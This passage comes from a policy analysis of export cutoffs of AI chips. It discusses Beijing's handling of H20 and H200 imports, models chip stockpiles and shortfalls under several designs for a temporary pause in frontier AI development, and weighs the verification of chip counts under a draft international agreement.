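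Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: make them unlikely to succeed, threaten to retaliate, or offer the rival something better. Retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Offering the rival shared technology would conflict with chip denial. Protecting AI projects so that attacks are unlikely to succeed is therefore the approach most compatible with a cutoff. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the whole network of companies and facilities behind American AI more resilient. The RAND study likewise suggests spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares. Protection would lower the value of an attack however quickly chips are denied, so a coalition might reduce the risk more by protecting its data centres than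 by adjusting its export schedule.

### H20s, memory and H200s

Beijing's response to renewed chip sales offers a limited test of these arguments. After Washington promised in July 2025 to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, including ways to track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had such flaws. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Nvidia told investors that it sold only about $50 million worth of H20s between August and October. Slow licensing in Washington may explain part of the low sales, but Beijing was discouraging purchases that Chinese firms had been eager to make a few months earlier.

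At about the same time, Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its limits on HBM as part of a trade deal, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. This fits with Beijing's position on the H20, because an imported H20 competes with Huawei's accelerators, whereas imported HBM goes into them. Chinese planners seem to have wanted HBM, which was limiting domestic output, more than finished chips.

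Beijing treated the H200 similarly when Washington began to allow sales. In July 2026, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of the chips to train models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000, and officials wanted the firms to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

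By November, several large internet firms had each received about 10,000 H200s, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Beijing was leaving the chips in Hong Kong unused by withholding approval. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so these chips have roughly two-thirds as much computing power as all the accelerators that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. They also have faster memory than Huawei's chips.

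At the end of October, a seller on the mainland was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year before. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) cautions that this was a quote, not a confirmed sale. It also cites a university tender from October that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan each. The server quote works out to more than 750,000 yuan per chip, but that includes the rest of the server. Even the tender price was about $66,000 for a chip that was already two generations old.

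### Why a government might turn chips away

Beijing might hold back because it trusts domestic supply, fears dependence on American chips, or wants a stronger position in trade talks.

Trust in domestic supply is hard to reconcile with the market, where Chinese chips don't yet match the H200 for training and companies were paying heavily for the few H200s that got through. In the invented case used to calculate stockpiles and growth, a country with 1,200 accelerators in storage needed monthly output to grow by 2.7 each month to avoid a sudden fall in supply. If it turns away half of those chips, the required growth rises to 5.3. On these terms, planners who refuse imports would have to be confident that doing so will at least double the growth of domestic output.

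Huawei is limited mainly by memory and manufacturing capacity, and an import ban relieves neither in the short run. Protected demand can speed up growth when factories lack customers, but that is not Huawei's main problem. The longer-term gain could be larger, because Chinese companies that have to run their models on Huawei's chips will improve the software for those chips, and software is a large part of Nvidia's advantage. A government that expects the contest over AI to last 15 years might reasonably accept a weaker position for the first three years.

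Fear of dependence is a better supported explanation for the limits. CNA attributes them to worries about relying on American technology, and the rule that reserves H200s for training fits this explanation because it allows foreign chips where Chinese ones are weakest and steers the rest of the market to domestic suppliers. The complaint about remote shutdown, whether sincere or not, points to a further worry. A stockpile gives a government time only if the seller can't switch it off, so if Chinese officials really suspected that American chips could be shut down remotely, they would see little value in storing them for a confrontation.

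Bargaining could also explain much of Beijing's behavior. Washington allowed sales of the H200 after trade negotiations, and it had reversed its chip rules several times in return for other things. A buyer that appears desperate gets worse terms. By letting in small numbers of chips, Beijing could keep its leading companies supplied while showing that it wouldn't concede much to get more. Its request for HBM also supports this explanation, since Beijing was naming the concession it preferred.

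Beijing may well have acted on all three motives, and the evidence doesn't clearly separate them. Fear of dependence seems the strongest, because it explains both Beijing's preference for parts over finished chips and its willingness to accept high prices at home.

### Testing the views against the record

Each view of chip denial leads to an expectation about what a target will do when sales reopen.

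| View | Expected behaviour | Record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual denial calms the target | The government bargains and develops substitutes without haste | Broadly fits |
| Gradual denial raises the pressure to act | The government imports all it can before the next restriction | Companies tried, but Beijing held them back |
| Any warning or delay leads to hoarding | Buyers stock up on whatever remains legal | Fits the companies better than the government |
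| Other causes matter more than pace | Policy follows industrial and diplomatic aims | Broadly fits |

The record counts most strongly against the view that gradual denial makes a government feel it must act before a deadline. Chinese officials would be unlikely to have left 600,000 good chips across the border if they thought they were in their last months of access to them. But not all four mechanisms behind that view require a rush to import. Copeland's pessimistic state, which cuts its dependence while trade continues, could be just as worried about the future as a state that buys all it can.

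The chips in Hong Kong may also serve as an unofficial stockpile. A future American ban wouldn't by itself bring them back, and trucks could carry them to the mainland within days if Beijing approved. If Chinese companies already own them, the government has gained a reserve while keeping its import limits. However, the chips lose value every month and Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware. A planner building a reserve would probably have put them to work in mainland data centres. Beijing may therefore not have intended to create a reserve, even if it could still use the chips.

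### Companies and the state may see different windows

Chinese companies acted as if their supply might end soon. In October 2026, Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. At list prices the order was worth over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. The companies may have expected to receive only part of it, but it was several times larger than the $5 billion of orders that alarmed observers in 2023.

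A company and its government have different reasons to buy American chips. ByteDance loses customers within months if Alibaba has better models, and its managers must plan for next year's data centres. If the country becomes more dependent on American chips, the harm falls on everyone, so no single company has much reason to hold back. The government bears more of that harm and can wait longer for domestic factories. Officials may see a company's closing window as a useful opportunity to push it towards Huawei.

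Companies did nearly all of the buying before earlier controls took effect, so it shows that managers expected to lose access to chips. It is much weaker evidence that Chinese leaders felt pressure to confront anyone, because managers don't decide on embargoes or blockades. For company hoarding to raise the risk of conflict, managers' fear of losing access would have to spread to political leaders. That could happen if shortages closed important services or visibly held back the armed forces. In 2025 and 2026, political leaders mostly seem to have influenced the companies instead, by telling them which chips to buy and for what.

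### A test under loosening controls

Washington was loosening its controls during most of this period, which gave Beijing grounds to expect more supply. A buyer who expects better chips later has less reason to rush to buy today's. Beijing's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it expected no further supply.

Almost all the evidence about Beijing's choices also comes from before the controls tightened again. On 14 November 2026, EconoTimes reported that Beijing still hadn't approved large-scale H200 imports. The remote-access rule and Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments followed within days. No coalition has tried to fully cut off China's access to chips, tools and rented computing, so there is no direct evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to a sudden or gradual cutoff.

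How Beijing handles the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong could be a better test than the purchases of 2023 to 2025, because the government would be making the choice and buyers would know that no replacements were coming. If Beijing quickly lets the chips into the mainland after the November restrictions, it probably fears that its access is ending. If it leaves them in Hong Kong through 2027 while mainland prices keep rising, it probably cares more about independence than about its supply over the next two years.

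## Sudden or phased tightening for a pause meant to end

Unlike the American chip controls, which have no fixed end date, a cutoff that supports a temporary pause in frontier AI development would end on a set date or when some condition is met. This adds two requirements. The target must run short of chips before the pause is over, or the cutoff achieves nothing. The target's leaders must also expect it to recover afterwards, or they will treat the cutoff as permanent. Slow denial can easily fail the first requirement, because a restriction that takes two years to cause a shortage does nothing for a one-year pause, though it may still matter in a contest that lasts decades.

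### How long a pause might last

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. By pacing, he doesn't mean that companies stop training models, and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. One to two years is still a reasonable guess at how much time a temporary pause would have to provide.

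It is also longer than the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, based on release dates, and adds two months because American companies hold back their best models. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a 12-month American halt would use up the whole lead of about nine months. They would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn a lot from American models. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. But the states that pause would still have a reason to withhold chips.

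The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until it is safe, has drafted a treaty that includes rules on chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have members ban any training run that uses more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Members would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse them to states outside the agreement. They would also refuse to sell chipmaking tools to outsiders, and would need the consent of a council, whose first members would be the United States and China, to sell those tools to one another.

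Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking tools more strictly than AI chips because selling tools has a longer-lasting effect. An AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can make chips for many years, and a state might join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave. The council could also limit the world's annual chip production to enough to replace old chips but not enough to stockpile.

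Unlike a temporary cutoff of China, this plan includes China as a founding member, so the target is whichever state stays out. The halt also has no end date, because Scher and colleagues think that even five years might be too short. Over a long halt, the target's existing chips wear out, which helps the coalition. A pause of one or two years is too short for that. Even at the high wear rate of 0.3 a year, 74% of the target's chips would still work after 12 months and 55% after 24. Old chips would also lose less of their relative value than in a race, because the models they have to match would no longer be improving.

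Meanwhile, the same chips can achieve more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a job that needs 3,000 accelerators at the start would need only 1,000 a year later. Members of the draft agreement would therefore restrict research too, but a coalition can't do that inside a state that hasn't joined.

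### Twelve months and twenty-four

The target in the invented case puts 100 accelerators into use each month, makes 20 and imports 80. If imports stop completely and domestic output doesn't grow, the number it must do without during a pause of $L$ months is

$$(D-P)L - S,$$

or zero if the stock is large enough to cover everything. Every accelerator in storage when imports stop therefore cancels one that the cutoff would have denied.

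If the target has 300 accelerators in storage, a sudden cutoff causes a shortage after 3.75 months and leaves it 660 short over a 12-month pause. If the coalition announces the cutoff early enough for the stock to reach 1,200, the target ends the pause with 240 left. The suppliers also lose little, because they sold 900 of the year's 960 accelerators in advance.

The coalition could instead let the target import 60 a month in the first quarter, 40 in the second, 20 in the third and none in the fourth, with a cap on purchases so that it can't stock up beforehand. The original stock of 300 would last eight months, and the target would be 300 short by the end of the year.

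| | Missing after 12 months | Missing after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden cutoff, stock of 300 | 660 | 1,620 |
| Announced cutoff, stock of 1,200 | 0 | 720 |
| Falling quota, stock of 300 | 300 | 1,260 |

Notice weakens a short pause much more than a long one. The announced cutoff is useless over 12 months but achieves 44% as much as the sudden one over 24. If deliveries double during the notice period, each month of notice adds 80 accelerators to the stock, so a little over eight months of notice makes a 12-month cutoff pointless. With a grace period of about a month, like the one for memory in December 2024, the coalition would lose only about an eighth of the effect.

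Even the sudden cutoff leaves the target with more computing power than it had before. If it began with 1,000 accelerators in its data centres, it would have 1,540 after a year, compared with 2,200 without the cutoff. An Institute for Progress estimate reported by ChinaTalk gives a rough idea of how much time that difference represents. The institute puts the leading American developers' advantage in computing power at about 16-fold and expects this alone to produce a 13-month lead. If every doubling counts equally, each adds about three and a quarter months to the lead.

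On that scale, a sudden cutoff sets the target back by less than two months in a one-year pause and about three months in a two-year pause. If the target would otherwise have doubled its total every nine months, like the rest of the world, the setback in a two-year pause rises to about six months. This is a crude conversion of invented numbers, but it suggests that a chip cutoff can reduce the target's gains during a pause but can't stop them.

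The cutoff's usefulness also depends on what the pause forbids. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 16 H100s would need two years to reach their limit of $10^{24}$ operations, while a thousand would need less than two weeks. A ban on new chips can't keep a state with large data centres below that limit. That would require monitoring the chips it already has. A cutoff is better suited to preventing training runs far larger than any the target can manage today.

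### Five designs

Two other designs try to make a cutoff easier to accept. In one, the coalition stops normal sales without notice but guarantees a ration for civilian use, here 30 accelerators a month. In the other, the target freezes its total holdings until a set date, when supply resumes. It may install the 300 accelerators it has in storage, but anything its factories make goes into sealed storage until the freeze ends.

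| Design | Notice before the first cut | Shortage begins | Steepest fall in monthly use | Missing after 12 months | Missing after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced full cutoff | None | 3.75 months | 80 | 660 | 1,620 |
| Announced cutoff with a grace period | About 11 months | 15 months | 80 | 0 | 720 |
| Falling quota with purchase caps | None, but later cuts are known | 8 months | 60, then 20 more | 300 | 1,260 |
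| Unannounced cutoff with a civilian ration | None | 6 months | 50 | 300 | 900 |
| Freeze with a dated resumption | The length of the talks | 3 months | 100 | 900 | 2,100 |

An unannounced full cutoff denies more chips than any other design the coalition can impose by itself, but it requires allies to act on the same day and in secret. An announced cutoff requires allies only to agree on a date, and it gives their governments time to write the rules. It makes sense only if the pause will last much longer than the reserve does.

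A falling quota is harder for allies to manage than either alternative. The suppliers have to divide a single total among themselves at every step, because if three countries each sold the target 60 a month, it would receive 180. Companies would also have a new chance to lobby every quarter. But the coalition can stop partway. If the target agrees to join the pause after five months, deliveries will still be at 40 a month and can rise again.

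The ration delivers 360 accelerators in the first year, as many as the quota, so it leaves the target equally short. Because the ration's deliveries are spread evenly, the shortage starts two months earlier than under the quota but is less abrupt. Suppliers, shippers and licensing offices also keep working throughout, which makes the ration the easiest of the imposed designs to reverse.

A ration can still free up chips for AI training, because chips are interchangeable. A hospital that receives imported accelerators no longer needs domestic ones, which can then go to a company that trains large models. The coalition could avoid this by supplying the ration as rented computing. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent chips in member states, where inspectors can check how they are used. The target can't hoard rented time, and the provider can expand it again quickly. But a government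 that fears dependence on American technology, as Beijing seems to, might see little value in a ration that the coalition could end overnight.

In theory the freeze denies the most, but the coalition can't impose it, because only the target can seal the output of its own factories. If the target refuses, the coalition is left with an unannounced cutoff that has an end date, and the figures in the first row apply. Negotiating also gives the target time to stockpile. If deliveries doubled during four months of talks, the stock would grow by 320 accelerators and the 12-month figure would fall from 900 to 580, so the coalition would have to cap sales before it made the offer.

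A known end date can soften any of these cutoffs because it lets the target plan. A target that trusts the date can use 75 accelerators every month for the whole year under the quota or the ration, and 45 under the sudden cutoff. It uses fewer chips from the first day but avoids a sudden drop later. If it doubts the date, it has to hold some chips in reserve, and the shortage is worse than the coalition intended.

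But the end date doesn't remove the danger by itself. In the earlier bargaining example, the declining state fights when its rival's odds are about to jump from 30% to 70%. It would still fight if those odds were due to return to 30% one period later, because the rival could use its one strong period to fight or to demand a settlement worth as much as fighting. To remove the danger, the shift in power also has to be small while the pause lasts.

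That depends partly on what the coalition does with its own chips. Suppose its members stop training larger models but keep building data centres, and their total computing power continues to double every nine months. After a year they have 2.5 times their original computing power, while the target has 1.5 times its own under a sudden cutoff. The coalition could use that lead to start training larger models the day the pause ended, and the target would know this all year. If the coalition froze its own holdings too, the target would have much less reason to act before the pause ended. A mutual freeze is therefore the most reassuring design, though it is also the hardest to negotiate.

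### Effects that outlast the pause

Ending a cutoff doesn't immediately restore the target's chip supply. During the pause, chip factories use their production lines for other customers. If suppliers restart production only on the last day of a sudden 12-month cutoff, and production takes five months, as Epoch AI assumes, the target misses another 400 accelerators, for a total of 1,060. Politics can add to the delay, as it did after Washington approved H200 sales.

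The coalition could shorten the wait by having its factories keep making the target's chips and storing them in a neutral country until the pause ends. At the pace measured by Del Sozzo and colleagues, a chip stored for a year would have about 62% of the arithmetic speed of the newest. But 960 accelerators in a warehouse would still give the target's leaders a better reason to be patient than a promise to take new orders. The coalition would also be tempted to keep the chips if relations got worse.

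Domestic substitution lasts much longer. A cutoff assures the target's chip companies of customers, and once they have built factories and developers have rewritten their software for domestic chips, few of them will want to go back. If the cutoff in the invented case causes domestic output to grow by two accelerators a month, monthly output rises from 20 to 44 after one year and to 68 after two. If the target again had 300 accelerators in storage, a second sudden 12-month cutoff would deny it 372 after a one-year pause or 84 after a two-year pause. The first cutoff would have denied it 660 if output had stayed at 20.

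The quality of China's domestic chips may improve more slowly than their number. A speaker at a media briefing by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institution, said that China didn't plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for two years and might not make a dramatically better one for a decade. If so, substituting domestic chips would do little to help China through a single pause, and the coalition would see most of the effect later. Limits on chipmaking tools could slow this substitution, which is a reason to include them in a cutoff even though they have hardly any effect within a year. But if those limits continue after the pause, China won't have recovered what it lost, and if they end with the pause, it can buy the tools it will need for the next one.

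A target that expects another pause will also stockpile between pauses. After supply resumes, it can double its imports and store the extra 80 accelerators a month. In one year it saves 960, exactly enough to replace the imports it would lose in a second 12-month cutoff. The coalition could prevent this by capping deliveries after the first pause, but the target would reasonably conclude that the denial had never ended.

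This favours one long pause over two short ones. Two one-year cutoffs with a year of hoarding between them deny 660 accelerators in total, all in the first year, while a continuous two-year cutoff denies 1,620. Governments that aren't sure how long their safety work will take may prefer to start with a year and extend it if needed. They would keep most of the effect if they extended the pause before supply resumed, but they would break their promise to end it on a set date.

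### A reserve that lasts longer than the pause

A reserve large enough to keep the target's leaders calm can also supply them through the whole pause. With 1,200 accelerators in storage, they have no reason to panic about a 12-month cutoff, because they would not run short. With 300, they would run short within four months and go without many accelerators. With 700, they would run short after almost nine months and go without 260. Whatever the size of the reserve, the coalition cannot deny the target many chips without causing a shortage.

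A longer pause makes the choice somewhat easier. Over 24 months, a target with 1,200 accelerators in storage is unaffected for 15 months but still ends up 720 short. But the whole shortfall comes in the last nine months and starts with an 80% drop, which the target's planners can see coming more than a year ahead. If they expect supply to resume on time, they can ration the stock and use 70 accelerators a month throughout. If they don't, they have 15 months to prepare a blockade or an embargo of their own.

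A ration offers a better compromise than a reserve of the same size. An extra stock of 360 accelerators would get the target through a 12-month pause about as well as monthly deliveries of 30. But the target would keep the stock if it started a confrontation, while deliveries would stop immediately, so the ration gives it a reason for restraint up to the last month.

All of this assumes that the target believes supply will resume, which recent proposals give Beijing little reason to expect. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei thinks a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. In the essay where he argued this, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold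 War script* (Stan, 2026). Amodei later still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". A coalition that imposed a temporary cutoff on top of controls it meant to keep would have to specify which restrictions ended with the pause. The target would at best recover the limited supply it had before.

### When a count of existing chips would help

The coalition most needs to know the size of the stock when the runway is close to the length of the pause. Over 12 months, the target falls short by 660 accelerators if it has 300 in storage and by none if it has 960, so a coalition that can't tell which is the case doesn't know whether its cutoff works at all. Outside estimates of China's HBM reserve differ by about a third of a year's production. An error that large moves the start of a shortage by about four months, which matters a great deal in a one-year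 pause and less in a two-year one.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest counting chips at a starting date and then monitoring them continuously. Inspectors could do this with existing technology by visiting data centres and installing cameras, if the host government lets them in. Chips that report their own location would require less access to data centres, but today's chips probably aren't secure enough against tampering, so a pause that begins soon would have to rely on inspectors.

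Timing is difficult even with consent. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members 120 days, a third of a one-year pause, to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. In the invented case, doubled deliveries during those 120 days would add more accelerators than the target initially had in storage. The coalition should therefore cap sales before it asks for a count. Scher and colleagues also consider a staged count, in which states declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30. That would cover the largest data centres quickly, but they warn that it gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

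A coalition without access can still gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents from signs such as power use, but are unsure about those with 1,000. Chips, dies and memory stacks in storage use no power, so outsiders can count installed chips more accurately than the reserve, whose size determines when the shortage begins. Suppliers' sales records would at least show the most the target could have bought from them legally.

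The target has a good reason to refuse inspection, because a register of its chips would show a rival where to strike. Scher and colleagues say one advantage of gathering chips in declared sites is that other states could disable them more easily. A government is therefore likely to agree to a count only in exchange for something, such as a ration or a freeze that also binds the coalition. It might more readily declare a total without locations. The coalition needs only that total to work out the runway, but inspectors could hardly confirm it without visiting the warehouses.
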